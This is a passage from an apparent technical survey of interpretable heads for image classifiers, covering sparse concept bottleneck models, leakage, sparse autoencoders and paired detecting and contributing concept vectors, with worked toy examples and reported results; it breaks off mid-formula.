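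The most informative control used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which birds appear against backgrounds that don't match their habitat. A language model picked out the directions whose words were about backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues set those directions' strengths to zero. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy in the worst group of pictures rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered the two figures to 72.0% and 45.1%. The words had to be informative, because they were the only basis for choosing which directions to remove. But the choice depended on the broad subject of each list, and the language model would have picked out a direction whether its list contained "forest" or "bamboo", so the result doesn't establish that each word is right.

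## Can a classifier be trained to have a readable last layer?

A weight decomposition describes a classifier that has already been trained, and it leaves a residual that the concepts don't account for. One can instead train a classifier that first computes a score for each concept, and whose last layer computes the class scores from those concept scores alone. Koh and colleagues named this design the concept bottleneck model in 2020.

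If both steps are linear, the two together are a head like any other. Let the columns of $C$ be the concept vectors, as before, and let row $k$ of a matrix $S$ hold the coefficients $s_k$ of class $k$. Then

$$\text{class scores} = S\,(C^\top a) + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_k = C s_k$$

Like the design of Lyu and colleagues, a bottleneck has no residual, and removing the residual can introduce errors. In the toy bus classifier, the residual counted fur against "bus", which made "truck" win for one picture. A bottleneck with the same two coefficients outputs "bus" for that picture. Wheels and windows now explain the bus score completely, but the output is wrong if the picture shows a truck.

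*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) counts the method of Zhou and colleagues as an early concept bottleneck model, though it wasn't called that. The paper lists the method as preserving accuracy but not fully interpretable. Both are due to the residual. Post-hoc CBM, a method from 2022, can be used with or without a similar uninterpretable part. Without it, the method had a reported accuracy of 59.6% on the bird species of CUB, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary dense head, which uses every feature for every class. It had 112 concepts for a network with 512 features, so its class vectors could span at most 112 of the 512 dimensions of feature space.

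A large dictionary has the opposite problem. Once it has as many linearly independent concept vectors as there are features, $C s_k$ can equal any vector, so the bottleneck restricts nothing. How readable the head is then depends on how many coefficients in $S$ are zero.

### How training sets most weights to zero

The usual way to get a sparse $S$ comes from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They used no concept vectors and applied the weights directly to the network's units, but later bottleneck models adopted their objective and their solver. With $N$ training pictures, where $p_{y_n}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of picture $n$, the objective is

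$$\min_{S,\,b} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{y_n} \; + \; \lambda \sum_{k,i} \Big( \alpha\,|s_{k,i}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\, s_{k,i}^2 \Big)$$

The first part measures how well the classifier predicts the correct answers, and the second, the elastic net penalty, grows with the size of every weight. The absolute-value term produces the zeros, because a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would improve the first part at a rate above $\lambda\alpha$. The squared term matters when two features are nearly identical. The absolute-value term is the same for weights of 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, but the squared term is smaller for the even split, so the solution doesn't depend on tiny differences between the two features.

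As with the lasso, the solver lowers $\lambda$ in steps from a value at which every weight is zero. At each value, it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the first part of the objective, then shrinks them and sets to zero any that would change sign. This gives a series of heads ranging from empty to dense, and one can pick the sparsest that is accurate enough. Earlier solvers couldn't handle data the size of ImageNet, but Wong and colleagues report that theirs takes a few hours on a single graphics processor.

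This training doesn't use the original class vectors, unlike the fits to finished weights in earlier sections. Two heads can classify equally well even when their class vectors point in quite different directions, so a sparse head describes a new classifier, not the one it replaces.

### Can people find errors in a sparse head?

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues could cut the number of units per class from 2,048 to about 20 with little loss of accuracy. The sparse head they chose for their experiments scored 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for the dense one. When they kept only the ten largest weights of each class, accuracy fell to 69.8% for the sparse head and 58.5% for the dense head, so the largest weights of a dense head are a poor description of what it computes.

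They also tested whether people could predict the classifier's behaviour. Participants saw visualisations of five units that a class used, with their weights but without the name of the class, and chose which of three photographs would score highest for that class. They were right in 63.0% of cases with the sparse head and 35.6% with the dense head, where guessing would give 33.3%. The short list of units in a sparse class has a practical advantage here, because five units are a sizeable share of it but a tiny share of the units in a dense class, which left participants in the dense condition with little to work with.

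Wong and colleagues also studied the sparse head's mistakes. For over 30% of its errors on ImageNet, setting one unit to zero was enough to correct the answer. The researchers showed people such pictures with two visualisations, one of the top unit for the wrong class and one of the top unit for the right class, again without class names. People said the wrong class's unit matched the picture in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% when a random unit replaced it. People can therefore recognise the pattern behind an error, but they didn't have to find the error themselves, because the researchers had used the correct labels to select the pictures and the units.

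In a search for misleading cues, participants looked at pictures from two classes that strongly activated the same unit, described what the pictures shared, and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse head. Some of these patterns could mislead the classifier. Adding a chain-link fence to a photograph could change the classifier's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water could change it to "snorkel".

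All of this depends on units that people can interpret. A short list of weights doesn't help much if one of them belongs to a unit that responds to both letters and orcas.

### Replacing the units with named concepts

Label-free CBM, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, puts named concept vectors between the units and the sparse weights:

1. GPT-3, a language model, lists the important features of each class, the things often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
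2. Filters remove phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or to another phrase, or absent from the training pictures according to CLIP.
3. Training adjusts each concept vector until its scores across the training pictures rise and fall with CLIP's scores for the phrase. The comparison cubes the standardised scores, so strong matches count most. A concept that still matches CLIP poorly on new pictures is dropped.
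4. The elastic net fits $S$, with $\lambda$ set so that each class has 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared this model with a dense head and with a sparse head that used the raw units and had the same number of weights per class.

| Dataset | Dense head | Sparse, units | Sparse, named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |
| CUB | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
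| Places365 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |

Units did better on ImageNet and CUB, whose classes the network had already learned. Named concepts did better on the other three datasets, whose classes were new to it. This is probably because training on a set of classes produces units that suit them, so just thirty units work well, while new classes benefit more from directions chosen with them in mind.

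The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and only 2,048 features. If the concept vectors span the feature space, a dense $S$ could reproduce the original head exactly, so the lost accuracy would come from sparsity, not from missing concepts.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, trained a similar model that also shows where each concept is in the image. Like Akash and colleagues, they used CLIP and red circles to score the phrases, here in every cell of a grid. They trained the concept vectors to match these scores in each cell. Averaging each concept's map gives that concept's score. In a ResNet, averaging before or after multiplying by the concept vectors makes almost no difference, so this is again a factorised head.

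They report higher accuracy than the original network on some tasks. The concepts alone can't explain this gain, because a linear bottleneck on fixed features can't compute anything a dense head couldn't. The gain more likely comes from retraining the head with a penalty.

### Leakage

Concept scores can carry information that their names don't mention, which researchers call leakage. The toy bus classifier shows how easily this happens in a linear head. Suppose the bottleneck contains wheel = (1, 0, 0) and tyre = (1, 0, −0.1), a vector that training has tilted slightly away from fur. Then

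$$5 \, q_{\text{tyre}} - 5 \, q_{\text{wheel}} = (0, 0, -0.5)$$

which is exactly the missing evidence about fur. The classifier gets its old accuracy back, but a reader sees a class that depends strongly on tyres and wheels, with nothing about fur. Forbidding negative coefficients would block this particular route.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that even meaningless concepts can work well. They draw $k$ concept vectors at random in a space of $d$ features and find the best coefficients for approximating a class score $w \cdot a + b$. The average squared error is at most

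$$\lambda_{\max} \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big) \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ for } k \ge d$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The fraction $k/d$ is the average share of the squared length of $w$ that the random vectors account for. With 2,048 random concepts, a ResNet-50 loses nothing. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the names are right.

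In the proof, every class can use every concept. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at a fixed average number of non-zero weights per class, usually five. Their model, VLG-CBM, trains its concept vectors differently from Label-free CBM. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, searches for them in the training images. A concept counts as present only if the detector draws a box around it with enough confidence. The next table gives accuracy at five weights per class.

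| Features and dataset | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, CUB | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the limit controls leakage. The first four rows support this, but in the last row random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 percentage points and come within eight points of the dense head's 76.7%. The network in that row had already learned to separate the 200 species, and five almost arbitrary measurements per species are apparently enough to exploit that. A limit of five weights per class therefore still allows a lot of leakage when the network has been trained on the task.

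VLG-CBM's labels may also leak class information. Grounding DINO searches each picture only for the concepts the language model listed for that picture's class. If "striped tail" is on the list for lemurs but not for raccoons, every raccoon counts as an example without a striped tail. Training then pushes the concept vector towards lemurs in general, which would raise accuracy at five weights per class but make the concept's name less accurate.

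A shorter list of weights does have a clear advantage over the top of a long one. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in the version of Label-free CBM without the limit, 49% of its answers on CUB changed. For VLG-CBM, 0.12% changed, as expected, since its head already had five weights per class on average.

### Few concepts per class, thousands per picture

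Five concepts explain one class score, but the classifier's answer depends on all the class scores. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025; the later version of *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*) counts how many concepts affect at least one class score for a given picture. On ImageNet, the average was 4,238 for Label-free CBM (94% of its concepts) and 3,019 for VLG-CBM (70%).

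These counts follow almost directly from the number of classes. With five weights for each of 1,000 classes, VLG-CBM has 5,000 weights spread over about 4,300 concepts. If the weights were assigned at random, 69% of the concepts would get at least one. The counts also overstate what a person has to read. Someone who asks why the answer was "bus" and not "tram" needs only the concepts for those two classes, at most ten or so. The full count matters only for checking the answer against every alternative.

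Schrodi and colleagues reduce the count by selecting concepts separately for each picture. They learn unnamed concept vectors by factorising the network's features into two non-negative matrices. For a new picture, they compute the cosine similarity between its features and every concept vector, subtract a learned threshold for each concept, keep the $k$ largest results, and set the rest to zero. A sparse linear layer then computes the class scores. On ImageNet they keep 42 of 3,000 concepts.

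A class's weight vector can vary between pictures, because different concepts may be selected for each one. For any one picture, the head is still linear in the selected concept scores, and the class vector is the sum of that class's terms for those concepts. The coefficients in $S$ still describe the class as a whole, but only those for the selected concepts apply to a given picture.

Selection also limits leakage. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the learned concepts with random ones, accuracy dropped quickly as $k$ became smaller, whereas the model with learned concepts kept most of its accuracy. In a user study, people strongly preferred explanations that used the learned concepts to those from Label-free CBM, which often include things that aren't in the picture. But the learned concepts have no names, and Schrodi and colleagues represent them by example crops. When they asked GPT-4o,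 a multimodal language model, to describe the concepts, many descriptions were poor, especially for abstract ones.

### Heads made of zeros and ones

Weights such as 0.31 and 0.27 are hard to compare even in a short list. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, therefore allow only two values. Each class has exactly five features with a weight of 1, every other weight is 0, and there are no constants:

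$$\text{score}_k = \sum_{i \in F_k} a_i$$

Here $F_k$ is the set of five features for class $k$. All classes draw on the same 50 features, which the method selects from ResNet-50's 2,048. It chooses the 50 features, called $F$, together with all the sets $F_k$ by maximising

$$\sum_k \sum_{i \in F_k} \rho_{k,i} \; - \sum_{i,j \in F} R_{i,j} \; + \sum_{i \in F} \ell_i$$

The value $\rho_{k,i}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ and membership of class $k$. The penalty $R_{i,j}$ discourages pairs of features that correlate with the same classes, and $\ell_i$ favours features that respond to a small area of the picture. No two classes may have the same set of features. A solver usually finds the assignment in less than four hours for CUB and about eleven for ImageNet. The assignment then stays fixed while the rest of the network continues to train, so the features adapt to the head.

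QPM makes it simple to compare two classes. It gives Rottweilers and Dobermans four features in common and one each of their own, both located on the head. The shared features cancel, so the difference between the scores is the value of one class's own feature minus the value of the other's. This suggests that the model may misclassify a Doberman whose head is out of view, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show such a picture that the model classifies as a Rottweiler.

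Norrenbrock and colleagues examined the 25 pairs of bird species that people had described most similarly. The ratio of class-vector similarity to description similarity was 48% for QPM and 34% for the dense head. Two QPM classes that share $m$ features have a cosine of $m/5$, so even these very similar species share, on average, fewer than half of their five features.

Limiting the total number of features prevents the trivial solution of one concept per class. PIP-Net, a 2023 model that learns typical image patches, has sparse class weights but no such limit. In tests by Norrenbrock and colleagues, it used 731 features for the 200 bird species, and some of these responded almost only to a single species. QPM uses only 50 features on ImageNet. Each serves 100 classes on average, and it's hard to think of a visible property that so many classes share. Norrenbrock and colleagues expect that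 some features still respond to several unrelated things, and they don't measure how well the features match human concepts.

Their earlier model, Q-SENN, also allows one negative value, so each weight is $-\alpha$, 0 or $\alpha$. The table compares it with the other models on ImageNet. The dense ResNet-50 scores 76.1% in every row except the last.

| Head | Weights per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
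| Random concepts | 5 | 41.5% |
| Sparse head on units | 5 | 58.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 5 | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 5 | 73.2% |
| QPM | 5 | 74.2% |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 74.3% |
| Selection per picture (dense: 80.9%) | 42 concepts per picture | 79.3% |

Label-free CBM loses almost 12 percentage points of accuracy when it goes from about thirty weights per class to five. Q-SENN and QPM lose only about two points compared with the dense head, probably because they retrain the network to suit the five weights. Q-SENN's negative weights add almost no accuracy over QPM, which has none, although the two models also differ in other ways. Norrenbrock and colleagues consider negative weights a serious obstacle to understanding, so for them, removing these weights is clearly worth the small loss in accuracy.

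### Accurate answers from the wrong concepts

None of these accuracies shows whether the concepts are in the picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured this on CUB, a dataset in which people have marked which of 312 attributes, such as "black wing", apply to each photograph. Their measure is precision, the share of the concepts used for a picture that people had also marked for it. Panousis and Marcos call a model flexible if it can improve its accuracy by departing from what its concepts mean.

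They compared concept scores from a predictor trained on the attribute labels with scores from CLIP's similarity between the picture and the attribute's name. In both cases, a learned set of switches controls which concepts the head may use for a picture. The table shows two ways of training the switches. The $\ell_0$ method penalises an estimate of how many are on, and the Bernoulli method learns a probability for each.

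| Concept scores | Switches | Accuracy | Concepts in use | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | $\ell_0$ | 83.2% | 51 | 15% |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18% |
| Trained predictor | $\ell_0$ | 80.0% | 49 | 34% |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 54% |

The most accurate model in the table has the lowest precision, only slightly better than picking attributes at random. Random picks would have a precision of roughly 10%, judging by the two example photographs that Panousis and Marcos print, in which people had marked about 30 of the 312 attributes. The two Bernoulli models have almost the same accuracy and similar numbers of concepts, but one has three times the precision of the other.

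The switches may be part of the problem. The model sets them from the picture's full CLIP embedding, and it is trained only to predict the correct class and keep few switches active. Training doesn't require the "black wing" switch to respond to black wings, so the pattern of switches can become a code for the species. The selection method of Schrodi and colleagues is less prone to this, because it keeps or drops each concept based on that concept's own similarity to the picture.

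Panousis and Marcos define Clarity as the harmonic mean of accuracy, precision and sparsity (the share of concepts not in use), so it is low whenever any of the three is low. In practice it mostly tracks precision. A reader would surely notice if the first model in the table used 11 concepts instead of 51, but its Clarity of 0.33 would rise by less than 0.01.

In the user study, 50 people each saw the active concepts for 30 pictures and judged whether the classifier had answered correctly. Their confidence, averaged for each model, had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone, but a slightly negative correlation with the model's actual accuracy. People trusted the models whose concepts fitted the picture, even though those models weren't the most accurate.

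## How does decomposing weights differ from dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders?

Weight decomposition breaks down the class weights, whereas most research on concepts in image classifiers decomposes the features. This more common approach, dictionary learning, collects the feature vectors of many pictures and looks for one dictionary that can rebuild all of them. It then describes a picture of a bus as amounts of wheels, windows and road. Researchers use the class weights only afterwards, to see how each amount affects the class score.

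### Four methods, one problem

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that four common methods solve the same problem under different constraints. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the feature vectors of $N$ pictures, and let the columns of $D$ be the dictionary vectors $d_i$. The amounts of these vectors in picture $n$ form a list $z_n$, the picture's codes. The problem is

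$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_N} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert a_n - D z_n \rVert^2$$

Without a constraint, one could replace the dictionary vectors with mixtures of themselves and get the same fit. Each method rules out most of these mixtures in its own way:

- K-means gives each picture a single code of 1 and sets the rest to 0, which replaces every picture with the average of its cluster.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the dictionary vectors to be perpendicular and allows codes of either sign.
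- NMF allows no negative entries in the dictionary or the codes.
- A sparse autoencoder computes the codes with a small network and keeps only a few of them above zero.

K-means can't describe a picture that combines concepts, because it assigns each picture to only one cluster. PCA gives the smallest possible error for a given number of vectors, but it finds directions in which the pictures differ, so in a set of dog pictures it can miss the dog's head, which is in all of them. PCA can also rebuild a ResNet's features with negative values, which the network never produces, while NMF can only add nonnegative parts together.

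Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the features just before the head of ResNet-50, for ten ImageNet classes. The error in the table is the size of the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct, relative to the size of the features.

| Method | Relative error | Codes equal to zero |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% |

K-means uses one concept per picture, so its 95% sparsity implies 20 concepts per class. NMF used about 11 of the 20 for a typical picture. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise between K-means and PCA, partly because PCA's vectors changed a lot when they refitted them on different subsets of the pictures. All three methods have large errors, not far below the residuals that Zhou and colleagues found for class weights. Decomposing features instead of weights therefore still leaves a large part unexplained,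 at least with a dictionary this small.

CRAFT, a 2023 method, applies NMF after pooling, so its concepts have no position in the picture. ICE, an older method, applies NMF to the grid cells before pooling and can show where each concept is. Both learn a separate dictionary for each class from pictures of that class. Each dictionary contains only what those pictures show, so much of the evidence against a class is likely to be missing. For example, the dictionary for "bus" can include fur only if some bus pictures contain fur.

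### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE usually learns one dictionary for all classes, with far more vectors than there are features. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, give the standard form. An encoder computes the codes, and a decoder rebuilds the features from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(E\,(a - m) + \beta\big), \qquad \hat{a} = D z + m$$

The encoder first subtracts a learned offset $m$ from the features. Each row of the matrix $E$ belongs to one concept. The row's product with the shifted features, plus a constant from $\beta$, measures how strongly that concept is present. ReLU then sets negative results to zero, which gives the codes. The decoder sums the dictionary vectors, weighted by the codes, and adds $m$ back.

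Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $m$ and $\beta$ to minimise the average over many pictures of

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The penalty works as in the lasso, and the dictionary vectors again need a limit on their length. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest codes, chosen within each picture or across a whole batch. Others set codes below a learned threshold to zero.

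NMF has to solve a fitting problem for every new picture, whereas a trained encoder needs only one matrix multiplication, which makes very large dictionaries practical. Stępień and colleagues trained several SAEs on CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet pictures, with 16,384 dictionary vectors for 768 features and about 380 active codes per picture. The SAE that keeps the largest codes in a batch explained 97.3% of the variance. As with PCBM-ReD, a close fit with so many terms is weak evidence that the dictionary vectors represent concepts.

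### One score, divided in two ways

Suppose the codes rebuild a picture's features up to an error $e$, so that $a = \sum_i z_i d_i + e$. Multiplying by the class weights gives

$$w_k \cdot a = \sum_i z_i \,(w_k \cdot d_i) + w_k \cdot e$$

The class reading of concept $i$, $w_k \cdot d_i$, is how much the score of class $k$ changes when a picture gains one unit of the concept. For an SAE, the offset $m$ also adds the same amount, $w_k \cdot m$, to this score for every picture.

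The toy bus classifier has the weights (1.8, 0.8, −0.5), and its dictionary contains wheel = (1, 0, 0), window = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and fur = (0, 0, 1). The picture from the earlier example has the features (1, 0.5, 2). These three vectors can rebuild it exactly:

| Concept | Code of the picture | Class reading for "bus" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.625 | 1.8 | 1.125 |
| Window | 0.625 | 1.72 | 1.075 |
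| Fur | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The contributions add up to 1.2, the same score as before. The weight decomposition split that score into 1.2 for wheels, 1.0 for windows and −1.0 for an unnamed residual, whereas here fur appears by name as evidence against a bus.

In the earlier example, "truck" won on this picture with a score of 1.5. If the truck weights are (1.3, 0.4, 0), wheels contribute 0.81 to that score, windows 0.69 and fur nothing. Wheels and windows together add 0.70 more to the "bus" score than to the "truck" score, but fur lowers the "bus" score by 1.0, so "truck" wins by 0.3.

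Class readings can identify fur because they can be negative. A weight decomposition with signed coefficients would also find −0.5 × fur, but a signed fit can give overlapping concepts large coefficients that cancel. Class readings avoid this problem because each is a single dot product, computed without a fit, and doesn't depend on what else is in the dictionary. If "wheel" and "tyre" point in almost the same direction, their class readings are almost equal. The overlap instead makes the codes ambiguous, since the same picture could be coded as 1 unit of wheel or nearly 1 unit of tyre.

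Overlap also explains why wheels contribute 1.2 by one method and 1.125 by the other. Writing both the weights and the features as sums, and multiplying every part of one by every part of the other, gives:

| | Wheels in the picture | Windows in the picture | Fur in the picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel part of the weights | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Window part of the weights | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 1.0 |
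| Residual of the weights | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 1.125 | 1.075 | −1.0 | 1.2 |

Decomposing the weights gives the totals on the right, and decomposing the activations gives the totals at the bottom. The 0.45 comes from windows in the picture, but it counts towards the wheel part of the weights because the wheel and window vectors aren't perpendicular. If all the concept vectors were perpendicular, the two methods would give the same totals for wheels and windows.

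### Short descriptions of pictures, long descriptions of classes

In an activation decomposition, the codes are sparse and, with NMF or an SAE, never negative. The class readings can have either sign, and a reading is zero only if the dictionary vector is perpendicular to the class weights. With 16,384 dictionary vectors, "bus" therefore has about 16,384 non-zero class readings. In a weight decomposition, the class has a few non-negative coefficients, while the products $q_i \cdot a$ for a picture are dense and can be negative.

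A weight decomposition with five terms shows which concepts the classifier uses to recognize buses in general. An SAE provides no comparably short summary. Even for one picture, where only the active concepts matter, the SAEs that Stępień and colleagues trained had about 380 active concepts. A reader would have to sort their contributions and read the largest, and the rest could still be large in total.

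Activation decomposition is better for comparing classes. A single class's reading is as arbitrary as a single coefficient, but the difference between two classes' readings isn't. For example, the shift that removed the residual of "bus" earlier, which adds (0, 0, 0.5) to every class in the toy classifier, raises the fur reading of "bus" from −0.5 to 0 and that of "truck" from 0 to 0.5. The gap between them is still −0.5, so the explanation of why "truck" won is unchanged.

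### Which concepts matter most?

A concept can be common in pictures of a class without affecting the classifier's answer. For example, a grass concept may help reconstruct the features of a picture of a St Bernard on a lawn, even though the classifier doesn't need it to recognise the dog. Methods like CRAFT therefore rank concepts by importance in a separate step.

Fel and colleagues worked out what the common importance measures compute when only a linear head follows the features. The gradient of the score, which ICE uses, is the class reading $w_k \cdot d_i$, and it is the same for every picture, even those without the concept. Setting a code to zero and measuring how far the score falls gives the contribution $z_i\,(w_k \cdot d_i)$, and several more complicated measures rank concepts in the same order. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies, so it gives every concept an importance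 of zero on a linear head, where the gradient is constant.

They also prove that ranking by contribution is the best choice for tests that remove or insert concepts one at a time. The proof requires only that the score be a sum, so it also holds for meaningless vectors, as in the removal test for EZPC.

CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which can hide the sign of a contribution. It scales the codes by random factors between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the variation in the score each concept causes. With a linear head, a concept's share is its squared contribution divided by the sum of the squared contributions. In the toy picture, that gives 37% for wheels, 34% for windows and 29% for fur. Someone who saw only these percentages might wrongly conclude that fur is evidence for a bus.

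Contributions for single pictures can also show that a classifier recognises one class in several ways. For "lemon", Fel and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. In others it was a pile of round yellow objects, and the classifier was right about only 40% of those pictures. The peel texture also explained why the classifier had called an orange a lemon. A weight decomposition also gives contributions for single pictures, so one could use it to group pictures by their most important concept, as long as its dictionary contains the important concepts.

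### Detecting a concept and adding one

The dictionary vector for wheels describes what wheels add to the features. Measuring how much wheel a picture contains usually takes a different vector. In the toy network, wheels and windows both add to the first feature. The dot product of the picture's features with the wheel vector is 1.0, although the picture contains only 0.625 units of wheel. The windows contribute the other 0.375.

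The vector (1, −0.75, 0) corrects for this. Its dot product with the features is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, the right amount for wheels. But wheels don't add this vector to the features. The −0.75 is there only to cancel the contribution from windows.

Haufe and others explained this difference in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. They also gave a formula that finds the contributing vector $d$ from the output $z$ of a detector:

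$$d = \frac{\text{cov}(a, z)}{\text{var}(z)}$$

For each feature, the formula gives the average change that accompanies one more unit of the concept. It is correct only if the amount of the concept is unrelated to everything else in the picture. If wheels and windows usually appear together, the vector for wheels includes part of what windows add.

Zhou and colleagues took their concept vectors from trained detectors, so these are detecting vectors. They suit decomposing weights because a class weight vector is also a detector, for example of buses. NMF instead finds contributing vectors, which are needed to rebuild features.

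Suppose now that there are as many concepts as features, and that each has a detecting vector $q_i$ and a contributing vector $d_i$. Suppose also that each detecting vector has a product of 1 with its own contributing vector and 0 with all the others. Then both halves of the score split exactly:

$$a = \sum_i (q_i \cdot a)\, d_i, \qquad w_k = \sum_i (w_k \cdot d_i)\, q_i$$

The codes on the left side of the equation are the detectors' outputs, and the class readings reappear on the right side as the coefficients of a weight decomposition. In the toy network, the detecting vectors are (1, −0.75, 0) for wheels, (0, 1.25, 0) for windows and (0, 0, 1) for fur. Adding them in the amounts 1.8, 1.72 and −0.5 gives the bus weights, (1.8, 0.8, −0.5). With a complete set of matched pairs, the two approaches are the same decomposition. They differ when one of them requires few or non-negative terms,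 or uses one kind of vector for both jobs.

An SAE also has both kinds of vector, since the rows of $E$ detect and the columns of $D$ contribute. But 16,384 concepts can't form matched pairs in 768 dimensions, so many detectors respond slightly to other concepts, and the thresholds have to remove these false responses. For a given picture, the rebuilt score equals a constant plus the product of $a$ with the sum of the active concepts' encoder rows, each multiplied by its class reading. An SAE therefore gives a kind of weight decomposition, but the decomposition changes from picture to picture.

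### Learning both vectors

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn matched pairs without labels. Their method, EDDP, extends UIBE, which learned only detecting vectors and required them to be perpendicular. EDDP drops that requirement and changes the training in four ways:

1. A new loss limits the share of cells to which one detector may respond, so that no detector responds everywhere.
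2. The covariance formula gives each concept's contributing vector, but only from cells where the detector finds the concept. A cell that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so including the other cells would mix "no tree" into the vector for cars.
3. Another loss makes each detecting vector perpendicular to the contributing vectors of the other concepts.
4. The method moves the features of each picture to a point where every detector is undecided, then requires the classifier's probabilities to be as even as possible. The idea is that ambiguous concepts should leave the classifier unsure of the class.

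The last step has two versions. EDDP-U moves the features to the nearest undecided point, and EDDP-C can move them only along the contributing vectors.

EDDP recovered the true contributing vectors almost perfectly on artificial features made from three known concepts and some noise. Without the loss that makes vectors perpendicular, the error in the measured concept amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31. These features followed the model EDDP is based on, so the test checks the training procedure but not whether real networks fit that model.

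For real networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues changed the pixels of images step by step to strengthen a detector's response, and recorded how the features moved. The features mostly moved along the contributing vector, even though moving along the detecting vector would have strengthened the response fastest if they could move freely. For about 90% of the concepts in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, the cosine similarity between the movement and the contributing vector was above 0.7. This is fairly good evidence that the learned vectors describe what the concepts add.

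The next table compares EDDP-U with NMF, each with seven vectors for every eight features. Precision is the share of a detector's cells where people marked the concept the detector matches best. The distinct score, introduced earlier, counts each concept once.

| Network and training data | Precision, NMF | Precision, EDDP-U | Distinct score, NMF | Distinct score, EDDP-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 18.2 | 32.1 |
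| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.86 | 15.9 | 25.8 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.59 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, Moments in Time | 0.57 | 0.78 | 19.0 | 34.2 |

EDDP clearly does better on three of the four networks. However, its detectors miss most of the cells that contain their concept. On ResNet-18, EDDP-C's detectors found 20% of these cells, while labelled detectors trained by Zhou and colleagues' method found 60% with about the same precision. Several EDDP detectors often share a concept, and combining those with the same label raised the figure to 35%. An SAE would be the more natural comparison, but Doumanoglou and colleagues used at most one concept per feature and left comparing EDDP with SAEs to later work.

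More of EDDP-C's vectors than EDDP-U's consistently affect the classifier's answers. In EfficientNet, 673 of EDDP-C's 1,120 contributing vectors changed the probability of at least one class more consistently than random directions did, compared with 107 for EDDP-U. The difference was much smaller in ResNet-18, where the counts out of 448 were 304 for EDDP-C and 264 for EDDP-U. The test measures only whether a probability rises or falls, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect also passes.

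A small experiment with chess pieces shows why the two kinds of vector shouldn't be confused. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a network to tell bishops, knights and rooks apart, after writing the word "rook" in a corner of half the rook pictures. When every test picture had the word on it, the network classified them all as rooks and was right 34% of the time. Subtracting the word's contributing vector wherever its detector responded raised accuracy to 65%, but subtracting the detecting vector had no effect.

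EDDP calculates each concept's contribution to a class score by multiplying the class reading $w_k \cdot d_i$ by the amount of the concept above or below the undecided point. An absent concept can therefore count in favour of a class, which it can't do with an SAE because its code is zero. For a picture of a baseball field with a class score of 19.7, the largest positive contributions came from a batter's box, a baseball stadium, and the absence of a train and of a forest road. The train's contribution is doubtful because it would be negative without a correction for incomplete training.

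### A sparse autoencoder with a class matrix

EDDP learns its vectors without class labels and works out the class readings afterwards. ClasSAE, the method of Stępień and colleagues, trains the dictionary and the links to the classes together. It adds to an SAE a matrix $M$ with one row per concept and one column per class. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, and an entry near 1 links the concept to the class. If $n$ concepts are active in a picture, the score of class $k$ is approximately

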